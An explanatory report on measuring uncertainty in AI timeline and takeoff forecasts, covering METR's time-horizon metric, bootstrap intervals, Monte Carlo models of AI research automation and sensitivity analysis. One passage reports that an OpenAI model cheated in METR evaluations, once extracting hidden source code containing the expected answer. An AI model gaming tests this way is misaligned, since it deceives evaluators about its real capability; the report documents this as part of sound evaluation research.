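# Measuring the uncertainty of AI timeline and takeoff forecasts: ensembles, expert judgment and past forecast errors

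## What a timeline or takeoff forecast says, and where its uncertainty comes from

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated capability. A takeoff forecast estimates how long AI will then take to go from one high level of capability to a much higher one. The shorter that time, the faster the takeoff. Survey researchers, forecasting platforms, think tanks and small modelling groups publish these forecasts, and people in government and industry already base decisions on them.

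A timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach a certain level of capability, which forecasters call a milestone. A usable milestone comes with a test, so that people can tell afterwards whether AI has reached it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a milestone called Automated Coder, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group measures takeoff as the time from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

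*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), contrasts two other definitions of takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, and calls decades or centuries slow, months to years moderate, and minutes to days fast. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, uses economic growth, calling takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. The two definitions can classify the same takeoff differently if capabilities advance rapidly inside a laboratory that has not yet released anything.

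### A curve over dates

A complete timeline forecast is a curve that gives, for every date t, the probability that the milestone has arrived by then, F(t) = P(T ≤ t), where T is the arrival date. The curve never falls, but it may not reach 100%, because the milestone may never arrive. If a forecaster puts 20% on "never", the curve levels off at 80%. The median over all possibilities is then the date when the curve crosses 50%, while the median among futures in which the milestone arrives is the date when it crosses 40%, which may be years earlier. A forecaster who puts more than 50% on "never" has no overall median. A takeoff forecast has the same form, but its horizontal axis shows time since the first milestone instead of calendar dates.

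Forethought's *Broad Timelines* discusses the probability curve that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, drew for the arrival of TED-AI. The most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Under his curve, the probability of arrival is 28% in the US presidential term ending in January 2029, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after that and 24% later.

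Reducing that distribution to "2030" discards most of the information in it. As Forethought points out, nearly everyone who hears "four years" will understand something like three to five. Two forecasters could share a median of 2030, but if one is sure to within a couple of years and the other has Kokotajlo's spread, they will disagree about the chance of arrival next year and the chance that nothing has happened by 2045. Forecasts with different medians can also largely agree. The essay's median for a loosely similar milestone is 2038, eight years after Kokotajlo's, but its 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and the two distributions overlap heavily. Medians can also change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within a quarter. That change looks large when only the median is reported,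 but it is modest compared with the width of distributions like these.

### From a rate to a date

Many timelines divide how far AI has to go by how fast it is improving. A common measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

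If the milestone is a horizon of one work-month, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 hours, reaching it from 12 hours takes log₂(167/12), or about 3.8, doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, this takes 27 months and the milestone is reached in May 2028. If it doubles every four months, which is closer to more recent estimates, this takes 15 months and the milestone is reached in May 2027.

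The starting point is itself an imprecise estimate. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test set, which has few tasks hard enough to set an upper bound. Repeating the calculation from each end of that interval gives the following results.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | At 4 months a doubling | At 7 months a doubling |
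|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5.1 | 20 months | 35 months |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 15 months | 27 months |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |

Uncertainty about AI's time horizon in February 2026 shifts the forecast date by 15 to 26 months. Choosing between a four-month and a seven-month doubling time shifts it by about 12 months if the starting horizon is 12 hours. The comparison is rough because the rows span a confidence interval, while the columns are only two point estimates. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend more than any single model's horizon because the models share errors. An easy batch of tasks, for example, raises every model's measured horizon. Such an error moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope, but it does change the date when the line reaches 167 hours.

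The calculation also helps explain why the curves are skewed to the right, with a short early side and a long late tail. The early side is short partly because arrival cannot come before today. The skew also arises because time is distance divided by speed, so symmetric uncertainty about speed becomes skewed uncertainty about time. If the horizon might double three times, twice or once a year, 3.8 doublings would take 15, 23 or 46 months. Compared with two doublings a year, one fewer adds 23 months, while one more saves only 8.

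Slowing growth in the inputs lengthens the tail further. An AI Futures Project forecaster noted that computing power and the human research workforce grow more slowly the further out one projects, so late progress takes more calendar time. He added that new evidence should narrow a forecast on average, but evidence that pushes arrival later may widen it, because the same uncertainty is then spread over more years. Part of the tail also reflects the possibility that current methods will not be enough. Sarma and colleagues cite Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models as a route to human-level AI, who expects it to take "several years if not a decade" and adds that the distribution has a long tail.

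### Where the uncertainty comes from

The width of a forecast's probability curve comes from uncertainty about six things: what the milestone means, how capable AI is today, the values of the forecasting model's inputs, the model's structure, chance events, and whether people will decide to slow AI development.

Disagreement about the milestone can matter more than any other source of uncertainty. In one survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forecasts differ partly because some forecasters mean an AI that exists in a laboratory, others mean one in wide use, and others mean one that has visibly changed the economy. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. Agreeing on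 a definition does not remove all disagreement, however. Sarma and colleagues also find people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, who reach very different conclusions.

Present capability is hard to measure, as the table shows. The horizon figures also come from well-defined tasks that a computer can grade. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that horizons on real research work are far shorter, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, a 167-hour horizon on the benchmark falls short of a month of actual work, and the dates above are too early as forecasts of when AI will be able to do a month of actual work. Requiring higher reliability also makes the dates later. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than at 50%, which adds 2 to 2.6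 doublings, or 8 to 18 months.

The current speed of AI progress is also hard to measure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In votes on the company's chat, staff estimated that its latest model sped up their own work by as much as twelve times, but METR treated these votes as very weak evidence.

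Input uncertainty concerns the numbers that go into a model, such as the doubling time, while structural uncertainty concerns its equations. Trying every doubling time between four and seven months doesn't show whether the time horizon will keep growing exponentially, with a constant doubling time, or faster than that. The AI Futures Project reports strong disagreement on this point, enough to produce "vastly different predictions", and doubts whether any finite time horizon corresponds to Automated Coder. Structural uncertainty also covers whatever a model leaves out. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, considered its model overconfident in giving a 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035, and lowered his own figures to 60% and 80%.

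Even a perfect model of AI progress would leave some uncertainty, because progress also depends on chance events. An invasion of Taiwan could cut off most of the West's supply of advanced chips, a credit squeeze could stop data centre construction, or someone could stumble on a much better algorithm. Forecasters can give such events rough probabilities, but they can't tell from data about past AI progress which ones will happen.

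Unlike chance events, decisions to slow down respond to forecasts. A credible forecast of early arrival may prompt regulation that makes it wrong. A deliberate slowdown is a real possibility. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay calling for the industry to pace frontier development, and OpenAI proposed a measure of its base models' progress that could help with the pacing, as thezvi reported in *AI #197*.

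### Conditional forecasts

Forecasters can explicitly assume such decisions away. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its future forecasts would be conditional on AI progress going "as fast as is technically feasible", without slowdowns from, for example, government intervention. The group had previously been unclear about this, because its supplementary material implied that the forecasters allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of them explicitly assumed there would be none. It chose the condition because it considers such a forecast more informative than one that tries to weigh every possible degree of slowdown.

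This is a conditional forecast: the probability of the milestone by a date, given that something else holds. Anyone who wants to know when the milestone will in fact arrive has to put the missing piece back:

P(by t) = P(no slowdown) × P(by t, given no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(by t, given a slowdown)

Halstead's 60% for Automated Coder by January 2030 is conditional in this sense. Suppose a reader thinks a serious slowdown is 30% likely and would cut the chance to 20% (both numbers are invented). The reader's unconditional probability is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48, slightly below even, with no change in their view of the technology.

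A forecast that assumes governments won't step in is harder to check. If they do step in, a missed date no longer counts against the forecaster, and after a mild slowdown people can dispute whether the condition held. For policy, though, there is a case for making more conditional forecasts, provided that they come in pairs, one with a given action and one without it. Sarma and colleagues observe that a decision-maker who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether the action would change that chance. The decision-maker could learn this by comparing the two forecasts.

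### Telling a good interval from a bad one

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so about eight in ten of a calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals contain the outcome. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast is. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) gives the usual aim as the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated. Calibration alone is not enough, because for most questions a forecaster could make their 80% intervals calibrated by answering "between now and the year 3000" eight times in ten and giving a range that is almost certain to miss the other two times, which would tell readers nothing useful about when to expect the event.

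Scoring rules combine both qualities in one number. The interval score, in the form that *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty* (2025) sets out, is the width of the interval plus, if the outcome falls outside, 2/α times the distance by which it missed. Here 1 − α is the stated probability, so an 80% interval has α = 0.2 and pays 10 points for every year of miss. Lower is better. Say the milestone arrives in 2031:

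- The interval 2027–2029 is too narrow. It scores 2 for width and 20 for missing by two years, 22 in all.
- The interval 2027–2060 contains the outcome but scores 33 for its width.
- The interval 2028–2034 scores 6.

With the factor 2/α, forecasters giving an 80% interval get the best expected score by reporting what they believe are their 10th and 90th percentiles. Moving the late end out by a year always adds one point for width and removes ten if the outcome lies beyond the new end, so it lowers the expected penalty only while the chance of a still later outcome exceeds 10%. The same logic applies at the early end. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) notes that the penalty for missing rises as α falls, since an interval with a higher stated probability should miss less often. For a 95% interval, it is 40 points for each year of the miss.

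One outcome proves little, because a recklessly narrow interval of 2030–2031 would have scored 1. Calibration can only be judged over many resolved forecasts, which Sarma and colleagues say the field lacks. The interval score also works poorly for milestones that may never arrive, because a 90th percentile of "never" makes the interval infinitely wide. Forecasting the probability that the milestone arrives by a fixed date avoids this problem. The Brier score for such a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so a forecast of 60% by January 2030 scores 0.16 if the milestone has arrived by then and 0.36 if it has not.

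A forecaster has to choose the width of an interval before the forecast can be scored. One way is to collect many forecasts, from varied inputs, different models or different experts, and treat their spread as the uncertainty, much as weather services do with ensembles. The other is to measure how far past forecasts missed at each lead time and put errors of that size around the new forecast, which is how forecasters draw the cone on a hurricane map.

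## Running one model many times with varied inputs

Weather services have issued ensemble forecasts since the early 1990s. A parameter ensemble is a set of forecasts from one model, each made with different input values.

A weather model starts from the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at millions of points around the globe. Forecasters never know these values exactly, because instruments have errors and large parts of the oceans have few instruments. To build an ensemble, they make several dozen copies of their best estimate and change each copy slightly, by amounts in line with known measurement errors. They also vary the model's physics, for example by randomly scaling the heating from clouds, which are too small for the model's grid. Then they run every version forward. If a storm hits a particular coast in 15 of 50 runs, the forecast probability is 30%.

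The spread of the runs tracks real forecast errors because the atmosphere is chaotic. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1963 that two almost identical starting states can develop into completely different weather. Small errors grow exponentially at first. If they double every two days, an error of a quarter of a degree becomes 8 degrees in ten days. Two runs of the model drift apart by the same process that separates the forecast from the real atmosphere, so forecasts tend to miss by more when the runs scatter widely. If the atmosphere behaves like one more run from the same distribution, with variance σ², then the average of M runs has an expected squared error of σ²(1 + 1/M). With 50 runs, the typical miss is almost exactly the ensemble's standard deviation. Weather services can check this relationship against a new outcome every day.

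Running a model many times with varied inputs also works for AI forecasts, where it shows how wide and how skewed the uncertainty in the predicted date is. Weather forecasters have a further reason to do this, which is that small differences in starting conditions grow quickly in a chaotic atmosphere. That reason mostly doesn't apply to AI. On a steady exponential trend, two forecasts that start from estimates of today's time horizon a factor of two apart will still be a factor of two apart after five years. Differences do compound in models where AI speeds up AI research, but the modeller has to guess the strength of that feedback, whereas the equations for the atmosphere come from well-tested physics.

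### How METR measures the starting point

The starting state of an AI forecast is present capability, most commonly measured by METR's time horizon. The test suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts as the task's length. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and a scoring program marks every attempt as success or failure.

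To calculate the horizons in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers fit a logistic curve to each AI model's results. It gives the probability of success on a task that takes a human time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

The researchers choose the values of h and k that make the observed successes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope k determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/k), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if k is 1. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is only about a tenth of the 50% horizon, so k is about 0.6 and the curve is unusually flat.

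METR calculates its error bars with a bootstrap, which imitates drawing a different set of tasks. A program picks 79 families at random from the 79, with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It picks tasks within each of those families in the same way, and then attempts within each task. It refits the curve to the resampled data, records the horizon h and starts again. After many rounds, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded horizons are the ends of the 95% confidence interval.

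Resampling only the attempts would make the interval far too narrow, because repeated attempts at one task add little information. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that an AI model gets the same result on every attempt at a task in 83% of cases. If the attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60%. An AI model with a two-hour horizon therefore doesn't have an even chance on each two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

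The bootstrap is the closest thing in AI forecasting to a weather ensemble's perturbed starting states, because real test results determine the size of the perturbations. Its intervals have typically run from half to twice the estimate, and they widen as AI models approach the limits of the test suite. Adding long tasks helps narrow them. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, people had completed only 5 of those 31 tasks under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

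### Choices that every resample shares

A bootstrap can't reveal an error present in every round, such as an unsuitable curve. In March 2026 METR reanalysed its data with other defensible methods. The researcher who did the work concluded that the choice of tasks, which the bootstrap does cover, was still the main source of uncertainty, at about a factor of two in either direction. Most of the alternative methods lowered the estimated horizons of recent AI models.

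Other curve shapes cut recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. The logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. If an AI model has a 12-hour horizon and the slope k is 1, the curve gives it a 99.9% chance of success on a one-minute task, so a single failure there counts heavily against that curve. With k at 0.6, the chance is 98% and the same failure counts much less. A few careless failures on trivial tasks therefore flatten the fitted curve, and for an AI model near the limit of the test suite this moves the 50% point to longer tasks. When the reanalysis changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better.

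Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, had an even larger effect on Claude Opus 4.6, cutting its horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other AI models' horizons changed by 5–10%. Nearly all the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR's researcher saw the result as an example of how much a few tasks can matter.

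The task lengths are also uncertain. About 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. Noisy data tends to exaggerate the most extreme values, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than labeled. To correct for this, the researcher added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated backwards to zero noise. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, though he could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

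The table converts these changes into delays, assuming that the horizon doubles every four months.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Delay in reaching any later horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours | none |
| All tasks under 15 minutes count as successes | 9 hours | 1.7 months |
| Another curve shape, with the largest cut (35%) | 7.8 hours | 2.5 months |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7.6 hours | 2.6 months |
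| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 3.0 months |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5.3 hours | 4.7 months |

All of these values lie inside METR's original confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR assumed, however, that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian used a flexible curve instead and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Their horizons for some older AI models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. They also point out that a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Similar flat or steep stretches could exist beyond 30 hours, where METR's suite had no tasks.

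How attempts are scored can matter more than all of these statistical choices. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public AI model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the model's 50% horizon is 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

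The highest figure is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. It is also well above the 167 hours in a work-month, so under that rule AI had already reached the work-month milestone in June 2026. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

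### Errors in level and errors in speed

An ordinary error in the starting level has a limited effect on the forecast date. If the true horizon is half the estimate, reaching the target takes exactly one more doubling, or about four months, whether the target is a work-month or a work-century. An error in the doubling time affects every doubling still to come, so it shifts the date more the further away the target is. In METR's note on the limitations of the measure, a researcher said he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5, but he considered the slope more important.

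ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the horizons and the slope depend on human completion times by carrying the uncertainty about those times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The data needed to test one possible bias were not available. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizon would really be growing faster than measured.

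Changing the tasks can also change the slope. When METR enlarged its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Going from a 12-hour horizon to 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, so the shorter doubling time brings that date forward by about four months, roughly the same shift as a twofold error in level would cause. For a target ten doublings away, the date moves forward by more than eleven months.

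Time horizons can differ between kinds of work by much more than a factor of two. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, or five to seven doublings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, and on 35% of those that take four to eight hours. A rough extrapolation gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, far below METR's 12 hours for a model released in February. If the milestone concerns research inside an AI company, the forecast should arguably start from the lower figure, which adds about ten months.

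In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new METR measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

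### Drawing the inputs at random

A horizon trend has only two inputs, so one can try the combinations by hand. Models of how AI speeds up its own development have many more, and modellers usually explore them by Monte Carlo simulation, which means running the model with random values for the inputs. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher and the first author of the time-horizon paper, published a fairly small model of this kind in February 2026, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It forecasts when AI will be able to do 99% of the tasks in AI research and development. It has two equations:

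S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is the efficiency of AI software, and S′ is how fast it is improving. L is the amount of human research labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. C × S is effective compute, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of those tasks.

In the first equation, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. When f is 50%, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour as it would without AI, and when f is 99% it gets a hundred times as much. The exponents α and ζ represent diminishing returns. With α at about 0.2, a hundredfold increase in labour per task multiplies research output by only about 2.6. The exponent β determines how much harder further progress becomes as the software improves. With constant research effort, efficiency would grow exponentially if β were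 0 and only linearly if β were 1.

The second equation has the same S-shape as METR's success curve. The parameter v sets how quickly extra effective compute turns into automation. Kwa expresses it as 1/v, so a higher value means slower automation. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 times as much effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, and 67 times as much if it is 4.2.

These are the inputs:

| Input | Value or range |
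|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could do in January 2026 (f) | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of returns to research inputs, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns to labour and compute, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of further software progress (β) | 0.3 to 1 |
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | fivefold a year |
| Human labour (L) | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
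| Computing power (C) | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |

Kwa gives the uncertain inputs triangular distributions, in which the probability rises in a straight line from zero at the lower end to a peak and falls back to zero at the upper end. The simulation then works as follows:

1. Draw a value for each uncertain input from its distribution, independently of the others.
2. Set the remaining constants so that the model matches the chosen values of f and software growth in January 2026.
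3. Move forward in small steps of time. At each step, calculate the research output, improve the software accordingly, update labour and computing power, and recalculate f.
4. Record the date when f passes 99%.
5. Repeat with new draws, then sort the dates and read off the median and an 80% interval.

A simplified run shows how the forecast date depends on the inputs. It assumes that effective compute keeps growing at its initial rate of 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), and it uses the midpoints of the ranges for f and 1/v, 37.5% and 2.85. Going from 37.5% to 99% automation raises ln(f/(1 − f)) by 5.1, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(2.85 × 5.1), or about two million. At 13-fold a year this takes 5.7 years, so AI reaches 99% automation in September 2031. The date moves to the end of 2028 if 1/v is 1.5 and to May 2034 if it is 4.2.

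In the full model, growth changes over time. Automation raises research output, while slower growth in computing power and the increasing difficulty of software progress counteract this increase. Kwa reports a median of late 2032 in one part of his note and mid-2032 in another. In most runs, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times what it was at the start.

More runs make these summary figures more precise by reducing the simulation's random noise, but they don't narrow the range of forecast dates, because the input ranges determine its width. Kwa plots 40 runs, and with that many, a probability near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. With 10,000 runs, the standard error is half a point.

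### A larger model and its most sensitive input

Kwa built his model as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Project's main forecasting tool, the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. The larger model starts from METR's trend and a guess at the time horizon an Automated Coder would need. It converts these into the effective compute required, then simulates how soon a leading company will reach that level, allowing for changes in computing power and human labour and for AI's help with coding. Once an Automated Coder exists, the simulation also tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Like Kwa, the group draws the parameters at random and collects the resulting dates.

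One of the 33 parameters, the doubling difficulty growth factor, can move the date of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to Kwa. It sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. A simplified calculation in calendar time shows why it has so much influence. If the first doubling takes d months and each one takes g times as long as the last, then n doublings take

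d × (1 + g + g² + … + g^(n−1)) months

Suppose that d is four months and that an Automated Coder needs a horizon of about six work-years, which is ten doublings above 12 hours. Those doublings take 40 months if g is 1, 26 months if g is 0.9, and 64 months if g is 1.1. METR says in its note on limitations that there is little data on how far future growth will depart from a steady exponential.

Kwa left the time horizon out and worked directly with software efficiency and the share of tasks that AI can do, which he expects people can estimate more tightly. His model also rules out full automation and any faster-than-exponential growth that doesn't come from faster growth in the inputs. He calls these assumptions deliberately conservative. They remove the most sensitive parameter from the simulation, but people still don't know whether doublings will become easier, so some of the reduction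 in spread comes from the choice of equations.

### Finding the inputs that matter

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the result's uncertainty. The simplest form varies one input at a time while holding the others at their central values. In the simplified version of Kwa's model, varying 1/v across its range shifts the date by more than five years, while varying the initial f across its range shifts it by about 15 months.

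Kwa used a better variant, plotting the median date for each value of one input while all the others varied at random. Slow automation and a high β delayed the median most, and the other inputs had modest effects. Even with β at 0.9, the median was only 2034. Labour's share matters little because computing power and labour are both growing quickly, so shifting weight from one to the other doesn't change research output much.

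Changing one input at a time can miss interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. For example, if Automated Coder were only three doublings away, changing the growth factor g from 0.9 to 1.1 would delay it by little more than two months. At ten doublings, the same change would delay it by more than three years. A modeller who tested g only with a low horizon requirement would wrongly conclude that it hardly mattered.

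Variance-based sensitivity analysis takes interactions into account by dividing up the variance of the forecast date T. The first-order index of an input X is

Var(E[T | X]) / Var(T)

To calculate the first-order index for an input X, one fixes X at some value, averages the date over all the other inputs, and repeats this for many values of X. The index is the variance of those averages as a share of the total variance. This is the share that would disappear, on average, if the true value of X were known. The total-effect index also includes the variance due to interactions between X and other inputs. If it is much larger than the first-order index, X matters mainly in combination with other inputs.

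One can estimate these by hand for the simplified version of Kwa's model. If both triangular distributions peak in the middle, the standard deviation of the date is about 1.1 years. About 95% of the variance comes from 1/v, just under 5% from the initial f, and 0.2% from their interaction. A study that measured the speed of automation would therefore narrow this forecast far more than one that measured how much AI can do today. If some runs of a model never reach the milestone, T has no finite variance, and one would have to analyse another output, such as whether the milestone arrives by 2035.

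### Inputs that move together

Independent draws are convenient, but they can make a forecast too confident. Suppose that two inputs each contribute a standard deviation of two years to the date and that their effects simply add up. The variance of the total is

σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

where ρ is the correlation between the effects. If they are independent, the standard deviation is 2.8 years. If they always push the date in the same direction, it is 4 years, and if they always cancel out, it is zero.

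Whether the inputs are drawn independently matters most in the tails. Kwa argues that a date after 2036 would require both slow automation and a high β. If the triangular distributions peak in the middle, there is about a 10% chance that 1/v exceeds 3.6 and a 4% chance that β exceeds 0.9. With independent draws, both happen in 0.4% of runs. If the two inputs rose and fell together perfectly, both would happen in 4% of runs, ten times as many. The inputs could be correlated if researchers find the easy software improvements first and AI takes over the easy tasks first, because progress on both could then get harder at the same time.

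Independent draws also produce combinations of inputs that conflict with what people already know. For example, a run might assume that AI could do 50% of research tasks in January 2026 and that 1/v is 4.2. If effective compute had been growing 13-fold a year, AI would have been able to do 23% of the tasks in January 2024, but Kwa himself writes that automation was minimal before 2025. Discarding such runs would leave slow automation (a high 1/v) only in runs where the initial share was low, so the two inputs would no longer be independent.

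One remedy is to estimate the inputs jointly from data, so that each draw is a combination that fits the past. Another is to specify the correlations by judgment, as the AI Futures Project does for the parameters that govern how quickly AI improves at coding and at research taste. But correlation makes the sensitivity analysis harder to interpret, because learning the value of one input also reveals something about the others, so their first-order shares can overlap.

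### Where the ranges come from

Weather forecasters base the size of their perturbations on measured errors, and METR's bootstrap uses the variation in real test results. Kwa had no comparable measurements for most of his inputs. He calls the values "basically educated guesses", based on other timeline models and on asking around, and says he spent about 15 hours on the whole project. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that only some of its parameter values have an empirical basis.

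An input fixed at a single value adds nothing to the spread of results, however uncertain it is. Kwa lists the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two key uncertainties behind timelines, but he fixes the growth of software efficiency in January 2026 at fivefold a year. In the simplified version, threefold growth would move the date from September 2031 to early 2033, and tenfold growth to mid-2030. The speed of progress may also have been changing around then, because METR found a speed-up at Anthropic relative to the company's pace before October 2025. According to Infobae, METR attributed about 80% of that speed-up to the use of AI, but warned that its benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

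Comparing the spread of a model's results with its past errors would show whether its ranges were wide enough. Kwa wanted to test his model on data from before 2026 but thought this probably wasn't feasible, because the main effect in the model is the automation of AI research, and there was hardly any to observe before 2025.

The ranges therefore depend on whom the modeller asks. Kwa mentions that David Rein, another METR researcher, would put 1/v between 2.1 and 4.2 instead of between 1.5 and 4.2. In the simplified version, Rein's range moves the central date seven months later and narrows the spread by about a fifth, even though both researchers have observed the same things about AI.

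## Combining models that disagree about the shape of progress

All the runs in a parameter ensemble use the same equations, so their spread leaves out structural uncertainty, the possibility that those equations are wrong. Forecasters can see how much this uncertainty matters by fitting differently shaped curves to the same data and comparing the resulting dates.

### Four curves through the same results

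*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis that appeared on LessWrong in February 2026, did this for METR's time horizons. METR works in two stages, first estimating a horizon for each AI model and then drawing a trend line through the horizons. The reanalysis estimated everything together, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each AI model has an ability θ, like a student, and each task has a difficulty b, like an exam question. The probability of success is

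p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a is how sharply the task separates strong AI models from weak ones. Difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people need, plus a random amount, because tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for AI. The random part is large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

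Ability depends on the AI model's release date t, again with a random amount added. The reanalysis tried four curves:

- **Linear:** θ = c₀ + c₁t. Since difficulty follows the logarithm of task length, steady growth in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon.
- **Quadratic:** θ = c₀ + c₁t + c₂t². With a positive c₂, each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before.
- **Power law:** ability grows with a power of time, so growth can speed up or slow down. Fitted to METR's results, it speeds up.
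- **Saturating:** ability follows an S-curve and levels off at a ceiling.

The Brier score was 0.067 for all four models. The reanalysis also used ELPD-LOO, which measures how well a model predicts results it was not fitted to. To calculate it, one fits the model to all the results except one, takes the logarithm of the probability it gives the omitted result, and adds up these logarithms after repeating this for every result. The four totals were within about six points of each other, which the reanalysis treated as too close to identify a best model.

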